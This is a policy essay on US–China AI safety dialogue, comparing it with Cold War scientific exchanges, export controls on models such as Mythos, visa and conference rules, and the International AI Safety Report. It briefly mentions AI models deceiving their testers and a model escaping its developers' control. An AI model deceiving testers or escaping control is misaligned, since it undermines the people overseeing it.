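In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advises American officials to doubt that any guardrails will restrain China unless someone can verify or enforce them. He warns that a stable relationship could limit American responses while Chinese pressure continues. He also cites analysts who think the United States has only two or three years to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If the analysts are right, Beijing could benefit from fruitless talks, provided Washington postponed tougher measures during them.

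This argument is stronger against official talks than against unofficial ones. Professors and former officials have no measures to postpone, and Congress can restrict chip sales while they meet. Edelman replies to sceptics that unofficial groups explore ideas, which governments can then take up or ignore. Supporters of dialogue could also accept Harding's test of judging China by what it does after an agreement. American officials already complain that China has often failed to answer an existing military hotline, and they can see whether it responds more reliably on the new incident channel.

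Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought an official AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The White House had already accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories on an industrial scale. The military AI group's reply, that Chinese intelligence helps carry American arguments to Beijing, is a good one when the argument is about weapons testing, but a poor one if an engineer lets slip how a company trained its best model. Companies already set some limits themselves. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws.

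The worry about export controls has some basis in the Geneva talks of 2024. Harding wants the administration to reject any agreement that loosens the controls. But officials can refuse to negotiate over the controls, as the Americans did in Geneva, and unofficial participants cannot grant export licences.

Harding also raises the case of Min Zin, an American researcher on Southeast Asia. China detained him soon after the May 2026 summit, while he was at an academic conference the Chinese government had invited him to. In August the State Department determined that the detention was wrongful. Min Zin did not work on AI, but any American expert invited to a meeting in Beijing now has reason to wonder how much protection the invitation gives.

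Opinion in the Senate does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration's plan for talks because he wanted some international agreement on the limits of AI. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey and a former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details. Blumenthal did not rule out future cooperation, though he saw no path to it at the time.

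The Trump administration supports talks with China but opposes much of what some experts hope will come of them. Just after the September 2026 summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That week's agreements are consistent with his position, since a dialogue and a warning line between two governments give no authority to an international body.

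The statement is more awkward for scientists who present AI as a problem for all humanity. IDAIS began in 2023 with a call for coordinated global action, and people at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026 told Edelman that AI needed its own International Atomic Energy Agency. These scientists can reply that bioterrorism and cyberattacks cross borders, and that two governments cannot manage them alone. Edelman agrees that the risks are global, but he doubts that one organisation could move fast enough and expects several overlapping arrangements. An American expert who wants this White House to listen would do better to propose one of those arrangements and explain what the United States would gain from it.

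### Chinese suspicion of containment

In China, experts who warn about AI face a suspicion that Western concern for safety is a pretext for holding the country back. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, the Communist Party's flagship journal warned that Western measures on AI had grown into a "systematic ecosystem blockade". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who takes part in Track II talks, told Republic World that China probably hoped Washington would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology. Anthropic made that distinction harder to see when it left China out of early access to Mythos, because a decision it could justify by the danger of misuse also left Chinese banks and software firms less able to defend themselves.

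The suspicion has some basis. Harding opposes helping China narrow the gap in computing power and doubts that safety agreements would restrain China. To Beijing, that position looks like containment, whether or not it is described as "safety". Chinese experts can reply that AI could also harm China, whatever America's motives. A model that escaped its developers' control in Shanghai would be a problem for China first. Ng proposes a hotline on which either country could report an AI incident without assigning blame. The proposal fits this argument because China could use the hotline without accepting any limit on its industry.

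On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, gave this reply unusual support. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" in the milder sense of "intelligence burst".

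The essay's immediate value to Chinese scientists is political, because a researcher who wants to warn about loss of control can now cite a Party journal instead of an American company. It does not prove that policy has changed. Some people may take it as the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slowing AI development. It was also not the first sign of official concern. The Straits Times had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

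Chinese companies appear less worried. Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu have signed IDAIS statements. Their foreign colleagues may believe they are sincere and still want to know how much a signature affects what Zhipu builds.

### Whether suspicion has grown or faded

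American experts who talk to China probably face less personal suspicion than the Pugwash scientists did. Dodd's subcommittee questioned the judgement and associations of those who attended the conferences. Harding, Blumenthal and Kratsios criticize Beijing or international institutions without questioning the loyalty of American participants.

Today's AI safety experts face less suspicion than the Cold War scientists did, but they don't have more authority. Officials had reason to believe Wiesner and Doty because both had advised the president. Former Pentagon and White House staff in the security dialogues have comparable credentials, but few of the professors at IDAIS have a record of government service that could reassure an official who doubts their judgement about China.

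People may also stay away out of caution, before anyone accuses them of anything. Ng said in May 2026 that it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI. Her organisation wants more dialogue, so it has reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the situation she describes resembles that of 1960, when Americans withdrew from the Moscow conference for fear of attacks at home.

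Chinese experts are harder to compare with their Soviet predecessors because the relevant Party records remain closed. In one respect, their position has come to resemble that of the Soviet scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests with the Party's approval. Warning about loss of control has carried less political risk in Beijing since the *Qiushi* essay, so a foreign colleague will find it harder to tell whether an expert who gives such a warning believes it or is repeating the journal.

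## What security rules allow researchers to do

Two governments and two academies had to approve a visit before a Soviet scientist could spend a month in an American laboratory. The process was slow and often petty, but both sides had agreed on the rules in advance. American and Chinese AI researchers work under rules that each government makes alone and can change suddenly. They can still meet, study and publish together far more easily than Soviet and American scientists could, as long as they keep to work that is already public or soon will be.

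### Exchange by treaty and quota

In 1955 American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva and discussed how to increase contact between East and West. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts that the Soviets rejected a multilateral plan but were willing to deal with one country at a time. In January 1958 American and Soviet negotiators signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges, which became known as the Lacy–Zarubin agreement after William Lacy of the State Department and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador. The governments negotiated a new version roughly every two years.

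Each agreement set quotas so that each country could send about as many people as it received. Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, calls this "a primitive form of barter or horse-trading". Byrnes, who did research in the Soviet Union under one of the programmes, wanted scholars to travel freely. So did the State Department, but Moscow would open its laboratories and archives only under an official agreement. The Soviets mainly wanted technology from the exchanges, while the Americans wanted Soviet citizens to see American exhibitions and performers. American officials therefore often held up technical visits until the Soviets accepted cultural ones.

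Within this framework, the two countries' science academies made their own agreement. In April 1958 the Soviet Academy of Sciences gave a draft to Detlev Bronk, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Bronk took fifteen months to sign, partly because he thought scientists should be able to work abroad without any organisation's involvement. Under the final text, which the National Research Council reprints, each academy would send about twenty prominent scientists in 1959 and 1960 to lecture and observe research. The Soviets would also send eighteen people on one-month visits in fourteen fields, and each side would send six specialists for longer stays totalling 32 months. The Soviet list included automatic control and information theory, the fields on it closest to artificial intelligence. American requests included solar physics, probability theory and conditioned reflexes in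 primates.

The sending academy had to describe the scientist's interests, preferred dates and chosen laboratories at least three months before a visit. The receiving academy found hosts, and its government decided on the visa. American officials could refuse the visa, rule out particular laboratories or restrict what the hosts could discuss. A Soviet visitor also needed approval for a detailed itinerary, according to Slate's *Cold War map shows areas prohibited to Soviet travelers* (2013). From January 1955, American rules kept Soviet visitors out of most ports, coastlines and weapons sites, and many industrial centres. The Soviet Union restricted American travel similarly.

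Soviet scientists also needed permission to leave the country. The authorities often refused people who had once had access to state secrets, and no rule fixed how long they had to wait. Byrnes reports that the Soviet education ministry usually turned down American invitations to scholars who also worked at Academy institutes, without telling the scholars. The American academy could ask for a particular person but often did not get them.

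Soviet officials also screened incoming Americans. From 1958 to 1974 they rejected about one in seven of the younger scholars whom American universities nominated, and one in nine of the senior ones. In one case the education ministry accepted an American, but the foreign ministry then refused him a visa. The education ministry said first that the equipment he needed was being overhauled, then that a Chinese scholar was using the laboratory. It then offered him a place at another institution, and finally stopped answering letters.

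The resulting programme was small. Exchanges between the two academies grew to 167 person-months a year in each direction by the mid-1970s, or about fourteen people staying all year. They fell to 50 person-months in the early 1980s, which the National Research Council attributes to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme. The academies had also held 23 joint workshops by 1981. Between 1958 and 1975, academic exchanges in all subjects took somewhat more than a thousand American scholars to the Soviet Union and brought about as many Soviets to the United States. Byrnes points out that in most of those years more students came to the United States from Iceland than from the Soviet Union.

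Many Americans wanted even fewer scientific visits. In a Louis Harris poll published in December 1963, 69 per cent approved of exchanging young scholars, but 54 per cent opposed exchanging scientists and engineers.

The exchanges suffered whenever relations worsened, but they did not stop. In the summer of 1960, while the pilot of the U-2 spy plane was on trial in Moscow, the Soviet government expelled six Western exchange participants, two of them American, and the Soviet Academy postponed American visits. The worst year of the first decade was 1967, when academic exchanges were 30 per cent below their earlier average. Byrnes went to the Soviet Union that September to discuss expanding them and could not even meet the officials he had been writing to. Yet in December Doty's group met in Moscow with a first deputy defence minister present. Soviet leaders were evidently willing to allow talks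 on strategic weapons while neglecting ordinary academic exchanges.

### The break of 1980

The sharpest break came in February 1980, when the council of the US National Academy suspended joint symposia, workshops and new projects after the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, had been elected a foreign associate of the academy. The suspension was meant to last six months, but the council kept it in force until 1985.

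The US government was cutting contact at the same time because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1972 the two countries had signed eleven agreements on joint research in fields such as health, space and oceanography. By 1980 visits under them had dropped by 75 per cent, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). After the crisis in Poland, Washington decided not to renew the agreements that ran out in 1982.

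The academy's council let individual visits continue during its suspension, leaving each scientist to decide whether to make or receive one. It also exempted the new arms control talks, which it considered of the highest importance. The committee that began meeting Soviet academicians in 1981 could therefore keep meeting them, even though the suspension ruled out a workshop on experimental psychology.

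The suspension did little for Sakharov. By 1985 the council realised that its contacts with the Soviet Academy had become too weak to persuade the Academy to intervene in human rights cases. After considerable argument, the council restored the broader programme while Sakharov was still in exile.

### How American universities kept most research open

In the early 1980s some officials in Washington, especially at the Pentagon, wanted to isolate Soviet science altogether. They believed that Soviet visitors were collecting military technology, and in some cases they were right. According to the National Academies' account of the dispute, officials had papers withdrawn from international meetings at short notice and abruptly refused some visits.

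They also tried to make university hosts monitor foreign scholars. In September 1981 the State Department wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a Chinese visiting scholar. The letter, which the National Academy of Sciences reprinted, suggested that Qi have no access to source code, design data for computer hardware or any unpublished government-funded work. The university's president, Peter Magrath, replied that he would have to confine Qi to the student union or contact the department several times a day. An official answered that, under the law, releasing technical data to a foreign national was an export, so rules that did not affect a Canadian student might affect a Chinese one.

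Before the Soviet researcher Mikhail Gololobov visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the State Department asked the institute to keep him away from work on genetic engineering, nutrition and food supplements. The provost, Francis Low, replied that the institute could neither accept nor enforce these conditions.

The National Academy appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the whole problem. Its 1982 report, usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, much of it military, and that Soviet agencies had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But it also found that very little of the loss had come through universities or open scientific communication, and that restrictions would slow American research as well as Soviet spying. The panel preferred "security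 by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the United States would do better to stay ahead than to hide what it knew.

According to the National Academy of Sciences, the panel would have allowed limits on university research only if a technology met four tests. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use. It had to have direct military applications or involve production techniques useful to both soldiers and civilians. Sharing it had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls. Even then, unless the work deserved full secrecy, the panel wanted nothing stricter than keeping certain foreigners off government-funded projects and giving an agency sixty days to request, but not order, changes to a paper.

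The Reagan administration adopted much of this in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189, declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant, rather than limit who could hear about unclassified research. Most academics were relieved, but critics were less so. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive permits restrictions under existing statutes, which include the export control laws.

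These rules fit frontier AI awkwardly. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and expressly distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development. It would normally protect a university professor's paper on why models deceive people but not a company's unpublished test of an unreleased model, although a foreign colleague may have more need to know about the test.

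The methods of the leading AI companies might also pass several of Corson's tests, because they move into use within months and both soldiers and civilians want them. The fourth test is harder to pass because Chinese laboratories also build strong models. A panel applying the same reasoning today could plausibly recommend tight control of a few unpublished techniques and leave most safety research unrestricted.

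### The rules for American and Chinese researchers

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement between the United States and China in 1979. The two governments let it lapse, then renewed it in December 2024 in a narrower form, for five years counted from that August. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Universities and companies do not need the agreement to work together, but the exclusion leaves AI researchers without a negotiated arrangement like the one that gave Soviet specialists in information theory a place on a list.

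American visa rules restrict long stays more than short visits. In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The proclamation has no end date, and President Biden left it in force. The government has not published a list of the organisations, so applicants may not know in advance whether their old university is one of them. The proclamation does not apply to ordinary business visas, so a Chinese scientist could still use one to attend a three-day dialogue. However, a consular officer can send the application for security checks, which may not finish before the event.

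Today's rule on *deemed exports* follows the same reasoning as the Minnesota letters. If an American shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California, the law treats this as an export to China and may require a licence. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is information that researchers have published or intend to publish as fundamental research. An American professor can therefore discuss a published experiment with a Chinese visitor in any detail, but an engineer who explains an unpublished training method may be breaking the law. It is less clear how the rule applies to a description of how a model misbehaved, so a company lawyer would probably advise the engineer not to share one.

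In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual AI conferences, announced that American law prevented them from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions. US agencies have sanctioned the technology company Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and two leading universities, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The announcement seemed to bar many of China's best engineers from publishing at the conference.

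The NeurIPS ban was largely a mistake. The conference handbook of 23 March had linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude (The Transmitter, 2026). Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the NeurIPS foundation and its lawyers. The corrected ban applied only to people and organisations on the Treasury's strictest list. NeurIPS (2026) said in a statement that this policy matched those of other international conferences.

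By then the China Association for Science and Technology had announced that it would stop accepting members' applications for funding to attend, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. On 30 March, after the correction, Chinese technology groups were still calling for a boycott. The mistaken link had caused damage that the real rule would not have. Under the Cold War agreements, an American academy could at least have taken such a problem to a Soviet counterpart whose job was to keep exchanges going.

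China also restricts its own researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States and its allies unless the trip was urgent. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand, and afterwards to report what they had done and whom they had met. Soviet delegates had to report in much the same way. The guidance is informal, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply it or whether they have since relaxed it. Some company researchers still take part in dialogues, but they can attend more easily in China than in London or California.

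Congress could further restrict contact between researchers. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander noted that members were seeking tough new limits on what firms may sell to China and on who may use American technology in other countries' data centres. Those measures concern equipment more than conversation. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go further and forbid much AI research cooperation with Chinese organisations. Also in 2025, the House of Representatives tried to deny federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated, including on joint papers, with institutions it considered hostile. Negotiators dropped that provision from the final defence bill in December 2025. Bills not passed before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

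### The Mythos refusal and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly a company or a government could restrict access to a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. When a Chinese think tank asked for access, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

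Anthropic had already stopped serving majority Chinese-owned firms in September 2025. After the refusal, Chinese experts had to rely on the company's account of the capability that worried them most. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the two governments to keep access out of their talks. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea of access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

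The American government then went much further than Anthropic had. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government did not have to publish a general rule first.

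The letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). But on its face, the order treated a British safety tester and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no quick way to comply for only some customers and shut off both models for everyone.

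Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had this power. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information that pass from one party to another. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether the company has then exported anything. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law that worried developers and their customers.

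Accounts differ on how the episode ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the department withdrew the directive for both models on 30 June. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that the government had lifted controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Perhaps the department ended the original order but kept some of its limits by other means. Either way, most of the world's researchers lost access and partly regained it within eighteen days, without the US negotiating with any other country.

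The order did not forbid Americans to talk to Chinese colleagues about AI safety, but it made claims in those conversations harder to verify. An American expert could describe a dangerous result from Mythos, but a Chinese expert had no lawful way to repeat the test, and for a time neither did a foreign member of Anthropic's staff. Cold War scientists faced a similar limit, since no Soviet physicist could inspect an American warhead, but physicists on both sides could calculate what a bomb would do without access to the other side's weapons.

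### Far more contact, but little of it confidential

Ordinary contact between the United States and China is far greater than anything in the Soviet exchange. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2024–25, down by over a quarter from a peak of about 373,000 in 2019–20. In the early 1980s, the main Soviet programme for graduate students and young faculty brought at most 50 people a year. Fewer than a thousand Americans were studying in China in 2024, an imbalance that Cold War quotas would not have permitted.

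Many of these students stay and do research. In a 2025 study, the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. The Soviet exchange was designed to prevent visitors from staying, and almost all of them went home.

Joint publication has held up too, although it is a modest part of the field. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but barely grew in the last of those years. The magazine WIRED counted 141 collaborations between American and Chinese institutions among 5,290 papers for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, just under 3 per cent and about the same share as the year before. These counts go by where people work, so they leave out papers that Chinese citizens in California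 write with American colleagues.

Yet most of this contact is of limited use to a scientist who wants to warn a foreign colleague about an unreleased model. Joint papers contain only what both institutions were willing to publish. The many Chinese researchers at American companies can help people in the two countries understand each other, and they may know about unpublished dangers. But they have signed confidentiality agreements, and export law may apply to what they tell old classmates in Beijing. They also have the most to lose if accused of disloyalty.

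Cold War scientists could not lawfully share secrets either. Classification rules bound American weapons scientists, and Soviet rules kept many of the best-informed people at home. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did not travel to the West until 1988. But the best channels had institutional backing. When the National Academy suspended most of its Soviet programme, it decided in advance that the arms control talks would continue, and it kept looking for funding for them.

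No American institution has made a comparable public commitment to a dialogue with Chinese AI scientists, but so far none has needed to. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has kept meeting through years of poor US–China relations, and IDAIS has avoided American visa rules by holding all its meetings outside the United States. Professors and former officials are therefore about as free to meet as their Cold War predecessors were. Company researchers are less free, because their employers, American export law and Chinese travel guidance all give them reasons to stay away or say little.

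Open-weight models let researchers avoid some of these limits. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open, so an American researcher can download one, test it for dangerous behaviour and send the results to its developers without travelling. Cold War scientists had no comparable way to check a colleague's claims. But the most capable American models are closed, so a researcher in Beijing who hears that one of them has tried to deceive its testers usually has to rely on an American's account.

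## The International AI Safety Report and its standing in Beijing and Washington

The International AI Safety Report gathers published research on advanced AI into a single assessment, and experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts. A researcher in Beijing who cannot test a closed American model can still read what others have published about it. China has had a nominee from the beginning. The United States also had one but declined to back the February 2026 edition.

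### How the Report comes together

The report's mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The countries attending, including China and the United States, agreed to support a review of the science of the most capable AI systems, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the review and promised to staff it. The review was to summarise existing research, not produce new studies or recommend policies.

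As chair, Bengio has more power over the text than any government. Under the working rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. Each country that attended Bletchley can nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. If members cannot agree, the chair decides, but anyone who objects may ask for a footnote or appendix recording the objection. The interim report of May 2024 ended with a section on differing views.

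The rules drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to a UK government press release. However, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while Bengio's panel can only advise. His writers can therefore state an unwelcome finding plainly without Beijing or Washington approving the wording. But neither government has agreed to the text, so either can ignore it.

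More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including Singer and Munga of the Carnegie Endowment. Over thirty of them wrote it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, 24 senior advisers and the panel then reviewed a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to adopt.

The secretariat consists of staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Britain agreed to keep providing it until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The Report therefore depends heavily on one patron, as the early Pugwash conferences did on Cyrus Eaton. A government is less likely than Eaton to embarrass the scientists,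 but a future British cabinet could stop paying for the secretariat.

### Five publications in two years

| Publication | Date | Countries on the panel | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 30 | The same, with more on open-weight models |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | 30 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
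| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | 30 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 29 | Risks at the frontier of AI |

The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note warning that AI had improved since the writing stopped. In autumn 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report, so they published two shorter updates. *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, give the dates of these updates.

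The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly because the United Nations had set up its own panel with a wider remit. This edition appears to be the latest, so the Report has not yet assessed Mythos, which Anthropic announced two months later.

### China's part in the Report

China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the report's panel. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists him as a panel member for the interim report, and he also served on the panel for the first full report. He was still China's nominee in July 2025, when the British government updated its list of members.

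Two other senior Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, have been senior advisers to the interim report and every full edition, as has Stuart Russell. These three and Bengio, who chairs the Report, are the four conveners of IDAIS, and they can discuss in private what they have reviewed for publication. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing has been one of the writers each time.

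The Chinese contribution is still small. Ng was the only writer of the 2026 edition whose listed employer was in mainland China, and Yao and Zhang were two of the 24 senior advisers. Zhipu AI reviewed the first full report, but the listed industry reviewers of the second include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese company. This gives the Report a link to American companies that IDAIS largely lacks, but a Chinese sceptic could fairly call it a Western document that some Chinese scientists have commented on.

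At least one prominent Chinese institution has found the Report useful anyway. On 13 May 2026, the day Donald Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank, published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. According to aisafetychina, the essay cites the Report as evidence that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks is now a global issue, with Mythos as an example. It also warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, and argues that only China and the United States can bring the rest of the world to an effective response.

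The Report supports the essay's claim about rapid progress, but the argument about the two powers is CICIR's own, since the Report recommends no policy. Citing the Report probably helped because it let the think tank rely on an assessment in which China takes part rather than on an American company's claims. The citation is weak evidence of influence, though. People who write for China's foreign-policy establishment evidently know the Report, but the essay doesn't show whether any leader has read it.

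An international text may also be easier for Beijing to accept than an American one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that week that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defined alone. A report with a Canadian chair, British staff and a Chinese panel member largely avoids that objection.

### Washington's withdrawal

The American nominee in 2024 was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls on AI chips. Khan and Zeng advised on the same drafts. The interim report came out the same month that official American and Chinese delegations in Geneva failed to agree even on what to discuss.

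The Trump administration was unenthusiastic about AI safety from the start. Bengio's team presented the Report's first full edition around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI also cites a Times report that Washington wanted the summit's statement to leave out existential risk and the United Nations. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, while China supported it, as DW (2025) reported.

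Even so, the administration did not leave Bengio's panel at once. The July 2025 member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, as the American member. The November update still gave the panel's size as 30 countries. The edition of 3 February 2026 lists 29, the same countries as a year earlier minus the United States. If the November count was current, Washington withdrew its name in the ten weeks before publication.

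Bengio confirmed that month that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. This meant only that the United States kept its name off a list of countries that had nominated an adviser. The Report is not a treaty, and it carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent any government's views.

The Commerce Department has not explained the decision. Officials may have disliked the findings, or they may have wanted to avoid another international project, since the administration also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. The second explanation seems more likely. If the 2024 rules still applied, the American member could have stayed and asked for a footnote recording any disagreement. Washington also opposed the new United Nations panel in February, before the panel had published any findings.

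The withdrawal hardly changed who wrote the Report. Nine of the writers worked at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Report also involved two people well known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their presence matters in Washington because a critic there could point out that Bengio has warned for years that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears as "complete B.S."

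The larger loss was access. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and no American official now has that task. A message from Warren to the president would formally have gone through the general counsel and the commerce secretary, but she had a reason to read the drafts and a department to tell about them.

It is hard to point to a decision by a federal agency or Congress that rests on the Report. Officials and congressional staff may well read it, but the US government needs it less than others do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. Officials in Beijing cannot examine unreleased American models this way, so a summary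 of the public evidence is probably more useful to them.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years from February 2026 and publish a report each year. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists two members each from China and the United States. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. The Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are computer science professors at public universities. None of the four appears on the published lists of IDAIS signatories, so the panel has brought in people from outside the small group that runs the other channels.

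The two governments have treated the panel differently. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against them. China asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) a "core issue" in its work.

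China's request suggests that safety is not its main reason for supporting the panel. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement that month to establish it, and that it will probably be based in Shanghai. The United States attended the Geneva meeting, but the White House adviser it sent talked about adoption and economic growth.

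The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, just before the meeting. Like Bengio's other report, it makes no policy recommendations, because the two chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. However, the article came from Xinhua's English service, which writes mainly for foreigners.

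The panel estimated that the length of software task AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, so such reports age quickly. In February the other report had said that agents could reliably do tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, a figure that must have gone out of date within months.

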